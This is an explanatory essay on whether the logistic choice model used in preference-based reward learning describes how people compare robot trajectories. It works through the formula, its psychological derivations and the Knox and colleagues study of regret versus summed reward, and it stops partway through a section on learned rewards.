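# Does the logistic choice model describe how people compare robot trajectories?

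## What does the logistic model say about a person's answer?

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by showing the person pairs of examples of its behaviour, usually as short videos, and asking which is better. A program uses a few dozen to a few thousand of these choices to work out a rule that scores behaviour roughly as the person would, and the robot then plans or trains to get a high score. The method suits tasks in which people recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or put a number on it. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of an arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre.

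People waver and make mistakes, so the program needs an assumption about how their choices relate to what they want. Most methods use the logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model, or the Boltzmann model when people choose among more than two options.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. In version A, the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and passes 10 centimetres from the laptop. In version B, it moves at 10 centimetres per second and stays 20 centimetres away. Each version is a trajectory, a sequence of the arm's states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The question "which of these two is better?" is a comparison, and the person who answers it is the labeller.

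Speed and distance to the laptop are features, which are measured properties of a trajectory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses nearly the same scene, with a fragile cup at risk of slipping, and lists eight candidate features, including the distance to a person beside the table and the tilt of the cup, but also the distance to an apple and to a fork. Someone has to decide which of these count before learning starts. If a labeller cares about something missing from the list, some of their answers will look like noise.

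A reward function turns a trajectory's features into a number that measures how good the trajectory is by the person's standards. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If we measure speed in units of 10 centimetres per second and distance in units of 10 centimetres, A has the features (2, 1) and B has (1, 2). A cautious person might have a weight of 1 for speed and 3 for distance. A's reward is then 2 + 3 = 5 and B's is 1 + 6 = 7, so B is better by 2.

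### The formula and the noise level

The logistic model does not predict that the cautious person will always choose B. It gives a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the two rewards, and β, the noise level, is a positive number that multiplies the difference between them. The curve is an S-shaped sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 and crosses one half where the rewards are equal. With β = 1, the person chooses the better trajectory with probability 0.73 when the difference is 1, 0.88 when it is 2 and 0.98 when it is 4. The cautious person should therefore choose B about 88 times in 100, and the other 12 answers count as errors.

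Under the model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals β times the reward difference, so with β = 1 each extra unit of reward for A multiplies those odds by about 2.7. This can be tested with three trajectories. If a person prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time for the model to hold.

The name "noise level" can mislead, because a high β means little noise. The table gives the probability of choosing the better trajectory.

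| Reward difference | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Many papers use the temperature, 1/β, instead of β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward difference, so a labeller who was right 90% of the time on some pair is then right only 75% of the time.

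β cannot be determined from a person's answers separately from the scale of the reward. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward difference, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. The cautious person with weights (1, 3) and β = 1 makes each choice with the same probability as someone with weights (0.25, 0.75) and β = 4. A person who answers erratically therefore produces the same data as one who does not care much. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), a theoretical paper on the model, concludes that claims about the right temperature are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

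Researchers fix it in different ways. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which applies the formula to personalising models, requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. Each weight and the temperature then have a single value, as long as the comparisons vary the features in enough different ways. If every pair in the cup task traded one unit of speed for one unit of distance, the answers would depend only on the gap between the two weights, so weights of (1, 3) and (4, 6) would fit equally well.

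Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly omit β and let the scale of the reward take its place. They note that a separate β is useful when the program optimises something else besides the fit to the answers, because rescaling the reward may affect that other term.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) cap the length of the weight vector at 1, reasoning that multiplying all weights by a positive constant leaves the preferences unchanged. Such scaling doesn't change which trajectory the person likes better, but it does change how often the model predicts they will pick it. Their formula has no separate β, so the length of the weight vector determines how consistent the person's choices are in the model, and the cap limits that consistency.

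### Two ways to learn from the answers

One family of methods keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights of a linear reward and updates it after every answer. Sadigh and colleagues did this for simulated driving, and Bıyık and Sadigh built on their method and described the steps. The program starts with a prior, a distribution that represents its uncertainty before the first question. After each answer, it multiplies each weight vector's probability by the probability the formula gives that answer under those weights, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Because there are infinitely many weight vectors, in practice the program uses a sample of them, 1,000 in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments.

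A person might be either cautious, with weights (1, 3), or hurried, with weights (2, 1), each with a prior probability of 0.5. Under the cautious weights, B's reward is 2 higher than A's, so the probability of answering "B" is 0.88. Under the hurried weights, A's reward is 5 and B's is 4, so the probability of answering "B" is 0.27. If the person answers "B", multiplying each prior by the probability of that answer gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for cautious and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for hurried. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.77 and 0.23. If the person gives the same answer on another pair with the same feature differences, the probability that they are cautious rises to 0.91.

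How much an answer shifts the probabilities depends heavily on the assumed noise level. With the same two candidates and β set to 3, the first answer alone raises the cautious candidate's probability to 0.95. With β at 0.5, the program gives the same answer less weight, and the probability rises only to 0.66.

The exact curve matters less in this example. Bıyık and Sadigh state the logistic model, but they replace the sigmoid with a simpler function to speed up their sampling. This function gives an answer probability 1 if the answer agrees with the candidate weights, and a probability that falls off exponentially if it doesn't. In the cup example, it gives 0.73 instead of 0.77.

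These methods also use the formula to choose the next question. Sadigh and colleagues select the pair whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a weakness in this approach. A robot that tries to halve its uncertainty about the right speed may ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, and nobody can tell those apart. Their alternative selects pairs for which the program cannot predict the answer but the person, according to the choice model, will be sure of it. They acknowledge that this alternative is only as good as the choice model. If the model is wrong, the program both misinterprets the answers and asks worse questions.

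The other family of methods fits a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors chose the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The network gives each moment of a clip a reward, and the total for each clip goes into the formula, with β set to 1. Meanwhile, the robot trains on the network's current reward predictions, and its new behaviour supplies clips for further comparisons.

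The program fits the network by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answers people chose (some papers use the sum, which has its minimum in the same place). An answer with a probability of 0.88 has a loss of 0.13, and the opposite answer, with a probability of 0.12, has a loss of 2.13. A model that always predicts 0.50 has a loss of 0.69 per answer. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because people make errors. If people followed the formula exactly on pairs with a difference of 2, about one answer in eight would be an error, and the true reward function would have an average loss of 0.37.

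The sigmoid also determines how much each answer changes the reward. When the program adjusts the predicted difference between two clips, it weights the adjustment by one minus the probability that the model had given to the answer. An expected answer with a probability of 0.98 therefore has a weight of only 0.02, while a mistaken answer on the same pair has a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

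The two procedures use the same probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy loss means looking for the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable, and the Bayesian update multiplies together the probabilities of those answers. Sadigh and colleagues get a spread of candidate reward functions, while a single network gives one estimate, though Christiano and colleagues recover some of the spread by training several networks on resampled data. The same formula and loss are still used on physical robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use them to fit rewards for a Franka arm that folds shorts, plates toast and sets a table.

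### Five claims in one formula

What looks like a single assumption contains at least five, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. People judge a trajectory by its summed reward. They add up how good each moment is, and the total is all that counts. Knox and colleagues, who call the sum over a segment its partial return, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best possible ones. Their alternative keeps the sigmoid and changes only what goes into it. Torne and colleagues doubt that one total exists to be judged: if one trajectory is faster and the other safer, as in the cup example, it is unclear which a person should prefer overall. They ask about speed and safety separately and apply the sigmoid to each.

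2. The error rate follows a sigmoid. With β = 1, people choose the worse trajectory 27% of the time at a difference of 1, 12% at 2 and 2% at 4, and the rate goes on falling towards zero. Christiano and colleagues did not believe the last part and built in a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

3. Only the difference in reward matters. Two excellent ways of carrying the cup, 2 apart in reward, are exactly as hard to tell apart as two dreadful ways that are also 2 apart. It makes no difference either whether the two videos look alike.

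4. One noise level fits everyone. A robotics student and someone who has never seen a robot arm have the same β, and so does a single labeller on the first question and on the fiftieth. Bıyık and colleagues mention in an appendix that a program could learn β for how noisy a user's choices are, but their main formula has no such parameter.

5. Errors are independent. Given the rewards, a slip on one comparison does not make a slip on the next more or less likely. The rise from 0.77 to 0.91 in the worked example depended on this. If the labeller had misread the task and simply repeated the misreading, the second answer would have added much less than the sum credits it with.

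### How to test a model of choices when the reward is hidden

Suppose a labeller picks A, the fast pass close to the laptop. The labeller may be a cautious person who made an error or a hurried person who answered correctly. The program cannot observe the person's reward, so it infers the reward from the same answers that a test of the model would have to mark as right or wrong. Answers about a single pair cannot test the model, because every choice frequency between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward difference.

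*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses simulated labellers, whose answers come from applying the logistic formula to a reward that the experimenters wrote down. Such experiments can show how well an algorithm learns if the model is true, and how its performance changes as β falls, but they provide no evidence about whether the model describes people. That evidence comes from three kinds of study.

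Researchers can teach people a known reward. Knox and colleagues had participants steer a delivery van around a grid map, with every reward in US dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each square of road cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Because the experimenters know the reward, they can compute the difference in reward for every pair, count errors at each size of difference, and interpret β in dollars.

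A drawback is that participants judge someone else's goal. How they apply a rule learned minutes earlier may differ from how they react to hot coffee near their own laptop, and an arithmetic slip or a forgotten rule looks the same as wavering between two options. The count of errors is also only meaningful if the horizontal axis shows the right quantity. If people care about something other than summed dollars, they will seem to make errors even on pairs with a large difference, although they answered consistently by their own criteria. Knox and colleagues also removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Removing them is reasonable for comparing theories of what people judge, but it probably also makes labellers look more reliable than an unfiltered group would be.

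Researchers can instead ask the same person the same question many times. The share of "A" answers then estimates the choice probability directly, without knowledge of the reward. With three or more trajectories, researchers can also check whether the odds multiply as the formula requires. However, someone who recognises the pair may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, and the repetitions are then not separate measurements. Rare errors also take many repetitions to measure. A person who errs 2% of the time has a 67% chance of making no errors in 20 repetitions, and a person who errs 5% of the time still has a 36% chance, so 20 answers without an error hardly distinguish the two. Repetition also measures only consistency, so it cannot show what the person was judging or whether a steady answer matches what they want.

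The third option is to fit the model on some of the answers and predict the rest. This works with real preferences and ordinary data sets, and it allows rival models to be compared by the same measure. Knox and colleagues divided their answers into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after fitting a scale factor for the reward on the other nine. Always predicting 0.50 gave a loss of 0.69, the logistic model with summed reward gave 0.62, and the version with regret gave 0.57. The typical probability given to the answer people chose was 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 respectively. Regret describes these participants better, but neither version predicts individual answers well. Both versions pass their scores through the same sigmoid, so the comparison doesn't test the shape of the curve. It is also unclear how far the loss could fall below 0.57, because nobody knows how much of it is noise that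 no model could predict.

Held-out answers are a weaker test of the logistic model when the program also has to learn the reward, because a flexible reward function can compensate for a wrong curve. For example, labellers might err 12% of the time on pairs whose rewards truly differ by 4, where the model with β = 1 expects 2%. A neural network can learn a difference of 2 for those pairs, which matches the 12% error rate in the held-out answers but is half the true difference.

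## Why would choices follow this curve?

Held-out answers often aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve, so it matters whether there is any other reason to expect a sigmoid. Psychologists and economists have found at least four. Each makes different assumptions about how people choose, and each requires something different to be true of a labeller watching two robot videos.

### Luce's choice axiom

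In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule that assumes the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. The rule describes choice probabilities and makes no claim about the mental process behind them. If a person choosing among three trajectories takes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, then without C they should still take A twice as often as B, which is 67% of the time. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates the consequence that every option has a positive score, and the chance of choosing it is its score divided by the total score of the available options.

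The logistic model also requires the score to be the exponential of the reward, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*. The chance of choosing A over B is then exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), which is the sigmoid of the reward difference with β = 1.

The exponential adds no assumption about how people choose if the reward isn't measured in any other way, because we can define the reward as the logarithm of the score. It does add one when the reward is in dollars or is a weighted sum of features. If the score were the reward itself, the cautious person in the cup example, where B's reward is 7 and A's is 5, would choose B 7 times in 12, or 58% of the time, instead of 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards would lower this to 53%, while the logistic model would still give 88%. So the claim that only the difference in reward matters comes from the exponential, not from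 Luce's axiom.

The axiom requires that adding a third video not change the odds that a labeller picks the first over the second, which is doubtful when the third is nearly a copy of one of them. The exponential means that one more unit of reward multiplies a video's score by the same factor, however well or badly the arm moves. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that checking the axiom in full requires data on every possible set of options. Most robot studies show people only pairs, so researchers can rarely do this.

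### Noisy impressions of each video

In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that people form a new impression of an option's value each time they consider it. The impression equals the true value plus a random error, and people choose the option with the higher impression. Economists call this random utility. Under this model, a labeller always picks the video that seems better at that moment, but the errors sometimes make the worse one seem better.

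The shape of the curve depends on the distribution of the errors. Thurstone used the normal distribution, which gives the probit model. The logistic model requires the difference between the two errors to follow a logistic distribution. This happens when the errors are drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail.

We can see why by imagining that each trajectory has an alarm clock that goes off at a random time, with a constant rate of exp(R), where R is the trajectory's reward. The chance that A's clock goes off first is A's rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is Luce's rule again. If we take minus the logarithm of each time, the earliest alarm has the highest number, and each number equals the trajectory's reward plus a Gumbel error. Yellott proves this algebraically and credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley.

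In economics the model is mainly associated with Daniel McFadden. According to Koyejo's lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, McFadden used choice models to predict demand for the Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built, and received the Nobel prize in 2000 for his theory of discrete choice.

Yellott offers one argument for why a labeller's errors would follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or among several identical servings of each. If the chance of ending up with coffee should be the same in both cases, the errors must be Gumbel. But this argument concerns sets of three or more options. For pairs, Yellott proves that other error distributions also produce logistic differences, so we can't tell from comparisons of two videos whether the errors are Gumbel.

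The Gumbel distribution also arises as the limit for the largest of many independent random numbers, so it might suit a labeller who judges a clip by its single most striking moment. If labellers instead add up how good each moment is, as the usual reward model assumes, the sum of their many small errors tends towards a normal distribution, which would make Thurstone's curve the more natural choice.

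The errors need not be fully independent, because an error that raises or lowers both impressions equally, such as one caused by the labeller's bad mood, cancels in the comparison. The part of the error that differs between the videos must have the same spread for every pair and be independent from one comparison to the next. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper on rewards for language models, drops the Gumbel shape and allows the distribution of scores for one answer to have several peaks, so that it can represent disagreement among annotators.

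### Can data tell normal errors from logistic ones?

Researchers can hardly tell a logistic curve from a cumulative normal curve using people's choices unless errors are very rare and they collect a great many answers. Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009), in *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, looked for the scaling that best matches the two curves. With a factor of 1.702, the largest gap between them is 0.0095, less than one percentage point. *Robust Approximate Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Barker Dynamics* (2024) uses the same bound and states that it holds along the whole curve.

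The table compares how often a person chooses the worse trajectory under each curve, with β = 1 for the logistic.

| Reward difference | Errors, logistic | Errors, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% |

The gap between the two theories' predictions is near its widest at a difference of 1. Even there, a researcher who already knew the scale of the reward would need about 9,000 answers on the same pair for the gap to reach two standard errors. Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, reached much the same conclusion, that the two theories usually differ by less than one percentage point and that deciding between them would take thousands of observations on each pair.

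The bottom rows look different if we compare ratios. At a difference of 6, the logistic model predicts more than ten times as many errors as the normal one. Linacre (1997), in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function and the Logistic Ogive*, describes the same divergence through the scaling factor needed to match the curves, which is about 1.6 near the middle and 1.8 where the probability reaches 96%. These ratios affect learning because cross-entropy loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. An error on a pair 6 apart has a loss of 6.0 under the logistic model and 8.5 under the normal one, so a program that uses the normal model will change its reward more in response.

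### Paying for deliberation

In another derivation, the person could work out which option is better, but being sure would take too much effort. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) summarises a version by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. The person begins indifferent between the options and can use effort to move away from indifference. The effort required is proportional to how far the final choice probabilities are from the initial ones, as measured by relative entropy.

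For two videos the calculation is short. Let p be the probability of choosing A. The person picks p to maximise

p·R(A) + (1 − p)·R(B) − (1/β)·[p·ln(2p) + (1 − p)·ln(2(1 − p))]

The first two terms are the expected reward, and the rest is a penalty for deliberation, weighted by 1/β. At the maximum, a small increase in p raises the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount, so R(A) − R(B) = (1/β)·ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are therefore β times the reward difference, which is the logistic model.

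In the cup example with β = 1, a person who doesn't deliberate chooses B half the time and gets an expected reward of 6. Deliberating until the probability of B is 0.88 adds 0.76 to the expected reward but takes effort equivalent to 0.33 of reward, for a net gain of 0.43. Becoming certain would add 1 but take effort equivalent to 0.69, for a net gain of 0.31, so the person stops at 0.88.

This gives β a meaning: it is high when thinking takes little effort compared with the reward at stake. The explanation also relies on three strong assumptions about labellers. First, they must have no leaning towards either video before watching. Someone who starts out favouring the left video 60 to 40 will have log-odds of choosing it that are 0.41 too high on every question. Second, they must have a stake in the answer. A contractor who is paid the same for careful and careless answers, and who will never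 own the robot, has little reason to weigh effort against the robot's reward. Third, their effort must follow relative entropy, and the mathematical convenience of that assumption is not evidence for it.

### Collecting evidence until one side leads

In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence over time, keeps a running total, and answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option. In a simple version, the evidence comes in separate glimpses. Suppose each glimpse of the two videos favours B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4, and the labeller answers once one video is five glimpses ahead.

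Every sequence of glimpses that ends with B five ahead has a mirror image, with A and B swapped, that ends with A five ahead. The original contains five more glimpses for B than for A, so it is (0.6/0.4)^5, or 7.6, times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so the odds of answering "B" are 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The log-odds of answering "B" equal the required lead times the log-odds that a single glimpse favors B.

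The drift-diffusion model treats the glimpses as so small and frequent that the total changes continuously. If the total starts midway between thresholds at +a and −a, drifts at an average rate v and has noise of size s, the probability that it reaches the upper threshold first is 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)). When the drift is proportional to the reward difference, v = k(R(A) − R(B)), this is the logistic model with β = 2ak/s².

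The drift therefore has to be proportional to the reward difference, which may not be true of people. For example, two videos may differ greatly in reward because of one brief near-collision that is easy to miss. The threshold also has to stay the same for every pair. With the glimpses above, a hurried labeller who stops at a lead of two chooses B only 69% of the time, so β depends on how cautious the labeller is as well as how well they see the difference. If people instead watch both clips to the end and only then check which side the evidence favours, the total evidence has roughly normal noise, and their choices follow Thurstone's curve. The model also predicts answering times, which could provide information about the reward that the choice alone does not.

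A different process leads to the same formula. Bower watched rats at the fork of a T-shaped maze, where they looked back and forth between the two arms before entering one. In his model, a rat looks at one arm and either enters it, with a probability that depends on the arm, or goes back to the start and looks again. If it looks left or right at random, its chance of ending up in an arm is that arm's entry probability divided by the sum of both, as in Luce's rule. The model predicted how often two groups of 15 rats switched between the arms before choosing. In this model, nothing accumulates from one look to the next, so a good fit to the logistic curve is weak evidence of how a labeller reaches an answer.

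### Log-odds add along a chain

All four routes lead to the same testable prediction: the log-odds add, because the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. So if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C 88% of the time. Odds of 2.7 to 1, multiplied by themselves, give 7.3 to 1, which is 88%.

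The same condition can be written without logarithms, as the product rule for triples:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

In the example, the left side is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12 and the right side is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, both about 0.064. If someone answers the three comparisons independently, they are as likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A as to give the three opposite answers. A person who mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks the rule. Because neither side contains a reward or β, no assignment of rewards to the three trajectories can reproduce percentages that violate the rule. This limits how far a flexible reward function can make up for a wrong curve.

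Suppose people choose trajectory A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The logistic curve then gives 88% for A over C, while normal errors give 89%. Yellott also analyses a threshold model by Richard Dawkins, which for pairs is equivalent to a curve that bends more sharply in the middle, and this gives 85%. Even if the first two percentages were known exactly, it would take about 650 answers on the third pair to separate 88% from 85% by two standard errors, and about 4,000 to separate it from 89%.

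Bower collected some early tests of the rule. In an experiment by Paul Young, rats chose sugar over wheat 55% of the time and wheat over casein 70% of the time. From these figures, the rule predicts that they would choose sugar over casein 74% of the time, and Young observed 73.8%. William Estes asked students to choose between colour combinations for cars and observed a choice rate of 89%, compared with a predicted 87%. Bower's own car survey found 71%, compared with a predicted 70%.

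The car surveys are weak evidence about an individual labeller, despite the impressive agreement. Each of Bower's 170 participants picked a favourite only once from each set, so his percentages are shares of a group. A group can follow the rule even if its members don't. With 170 people, a share near 70% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the logistic curve from the normal one or from Dawkins's. For robot trajectories, the rule would have to hold when one person judges the same three videos many times.

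### How the model reached robotics

The curve came to robotics mostly through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour. According to Cundy and Filan, early work implicitly assumed that people act optimally. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007 and a maximum-entropy version in 2008 allowed for noisy behaviour, and later work has mostly built on these two frameworks. Bobu and colleagues list applications to mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms, some for inferring what people want and others for predicting what they will do next.

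Bobu and colleagues stress that Luce's axiom was meant for distinct options, whereas a person who moves an arm or steers a car chooses from a continuum of trajectories, many of them nearly alike. Comparing two videos is closer to the original setting because the person again has two distinct options, but these are movements that unfold over several seconds, unlike tones or car colours.

Bıyık and colleagues introduce the formula as "backed by neuroscience and psychology" and cite four works, none of which tests how people judge robot motion.

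- Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2006) had people choose repeatedly among four slot machines with drifting payouts while in a brain scanner. The exponential rule described these choices better than a rule that usually takes the best machine and otherwise picks at random. This is real evidence about individuals. However, trying a machine that seems worse can be sensible, because its payout may have improved, and a labeller learns nothing comparable by picking the worse video.
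- Luce's book is a theoretical analysis. It supplies the axiom.
- Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman wrote a textbook on travel demand, where people choose between driving and taking the bus, for example.
- Christopher Lucas and colleagues (2009) modelled how children work out what someone likes from that person's choices. The exponential rule is an assumption about the person whom the children observe.

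So the support is one laboratory study of gambling, an axiom, a tradition of practical use in transport and a model of children's reasoning that assumes the rule. The evidence from neuroscience is also mixed. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) agree that neurons respond noisily, but they cite choice experiments that favour a model in which the brain scales each option's value by the values of the others. That model departs from Luce's rule.

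### The model as an approximation

Someone who rejects all four derivations can still use the curve. A learning program needs a function that equals one half when the rewards are equal, rises with the difference and levels off towards 0 and 1. The logistic does this with a single parameter, and standard logistic regression fits it when the reward is linear. Thurstone gave a similar defense of the normal distribution, which he chose because it agreed closely with his data. He added that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". Bower preferred Luce's rule partly because it was easier to work with.

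Treating the curve as only a convenient fit is reasonable, and it is probably why most people use the model. But β then no longer measures how much effort thinking takes or how much evidence a person needs before answering, and there is no reason to expect a value from one task to hold in another. The evidence for the fit must then come from comparisons like those the robot will ask people to make, and studies of choices between slot machines or bus routes provide little support.

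The approximation is also good mainly in the middle of the curve, on pairs that people find fairly hard to compare. Bıyık and colleagues' method is designed to choose questions that people can answer with confidence. People rarely make errors on those pairs, and the error rates predicted by the candidate curves differ by a factor of two or more.

The logistic and normal models share three assumptions: each trajectory has a single value, every pair has the same amount of noise, and each answer is independent of the others. The similarity of the two curves is not evidence for these assumptions. If a labeller's judgement gets worse as the videos get longer, the noise differs between pairs, and switching from one curve to the other will not correct for that.

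## Do people judge a trajectory by the sum of its rewards?

All four derivations of the logistic curve start from a number that measures how good each trajectory is to the person, but they leave open where that number comes from. Nearly every reward-learning program uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in a segment. This choice is separate from the choice of curve and is easier to test.

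Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car driving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the approach, the car starts in a safe position and heads for the wall, and the clip ends when a bad crash is imminent. In the other, the escape, a crash looks likely at the start, but the car gets away with a scrape. The approach has a partial return of 0 because nothing bad happens during the clip, while the scrape gives the escape a negative partial return. Someone who added up the rewards would therefore choose the approach, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most of their readers would choose the escape.

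### Partial return and regret

The usual model passes the partial return of segment A minus that of segment B through the sigmoid. Knox and colleagues replace partial return with regret, which depends on the value of a state. A state's value, V, is the reward a robot could still expect from that state onwards if it made the best possible decision every time. The regret of a single action is the value of the current state minus the reward the robot can expect after taking that action and then deciding as well as possible. It is zero for a best decision and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum over its actions, and less regret is better, so the order of A and B is reversed:

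P(A over B) = sigmoid(regret of B − regret of A)

If every action has a certain result, the regret of an action is V(current state) − (reward + V(next state)). When we add these up along a segment, the value of each state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Regret therefore includes partial return, along with how promising the situation was at the start and how promising it is at the end. Suppose the scrape reduces the reward by 5 units and the bad crash reduces it by 100, and the approaching car can no longer stop.

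| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The escape starts at −5 because even the best driving from that position ends in a scrape. With β = 1, the partial return model predicts that people choose the approach 99% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they almost always choose the escape.

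The same thing happens in tasks where the reward is constant until the end. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a goal, and a labeller compares two steps towards the goal with two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have no regret. Each step away wastes a move and requires another to undo it, so the two steps away have a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of answers favour the steps towards the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips and also predicts that readers will pick the one with less regret.

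The two models agree in many comparisons, though. If two trajectories start in the same state and run until the task is over, and each action has only one possible result, the start values cancel and the end values are zero. The two versions of the cup task therefore differ by 2 under either model if both start with the cup in the same place and end with it delivered. The models disagree mostly on clips cut from the middle of a task, such as those that Christiano and colleagues used.

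### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested both models with the delivery van described earlier, on a map of 10 × 10 squares. Besides the dollar amounts already given, a coin added $1 and a roadblock took away $1. A run ended when the van reached the destination or a sheep. Participants first drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two of these rules, and then on the map used for the comparisons. They then compared segments of three moves, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The analysis leaves out the "can't tell" answers.

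The analysis covers 50 of the 143 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nearly two thirds were excluded, 58 because of the comprehension test and another 35 because they preferred hitting a sheep. This filter may have helped the regret model in particular, because people have to understand the map to see where a segment is leading. But the designers deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares, which should have hurt the regret model.

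The most direct test looked at pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Among these pairs, people chose a segment more often if it improved the van's position more. The rank correlations were at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001) for differences of −1 and of −2, the only two with enough suitable answers for the test. If people only added up rewards, they would have chosen the first segment equally often in all pairs with the same difference, wherever the segments started and ended.

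This result doesn't depend on the sigmoid. Any curve that turns a difference in partial return into a probability gives the same probability to every pair with the same difference, so changing the curve's shape would not make partial return fit this result.

The earlier comparison of cross-entropy losses does depend on the sigmoid. Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value. Partial return and regret are special cases of this model, as the table shows.

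| Model | Weight on V(start) | Weight on partial return | Weight on V(end) | Loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | – | – | – | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return. The end of a segment counted almost fully, and the start counted about half as much as regret requires. These participants seem to have looked ahead to where the van could get, but only partly allowed for a bad starting position. In the car example, such a person would give the escaping driver some credit for starting in trouble, but less than regret requires.

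### How low could the loss go?

"Same" answers, like people's errors, keep the loss above zero. Knox and colleagues scored a "same" answer as half a vote for each segment, so the loss on such an answer is at least 0.69, even when the model gives each segment a probability of exactly 0.50. If a fifth of the answers were "same", for example, the average loss could not fall below 0.14, even for a model that predicted all the rest correctly and with certainty. The loss on a "same" answer is higher when the model is more confident, reaching 1.13 if it gives one segment a probability of 0.88. Neither model can predict "same" as a separate answer.

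The fitted weights lower the loss by 0.145 compared with guessing. Regret achieves about five sixths of that improvement, and partial return about half. Another model could achieve a lower loss than the fitted one, which uses only three quantities and the same sigmoid.

The size of the gap also depends on which pairs people saw. There are nearly 30 million possible pairs of three-move segments on the map, and Knox and colleagues deliberately picked many on which the two models predict opposite choices, which is a sensible way to tell the models apart. If the pairs had been picked at random, the models would predict the same choice more often, and the difference in loss would probably be smaller.

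### Rewards learned from the answers

A better description of people's choices helps a robot only if it leads to a better reward function. Knox and colleagues gave people's answers, but not the dollar amounts, to two learning programs, one for each model. Each program learned weights for six features of the map. The researchers then computed the best way to drive under each learned reward and scored it by the true dollar amounts, on a scale where 0 is moving at random and 1 is the best possible. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

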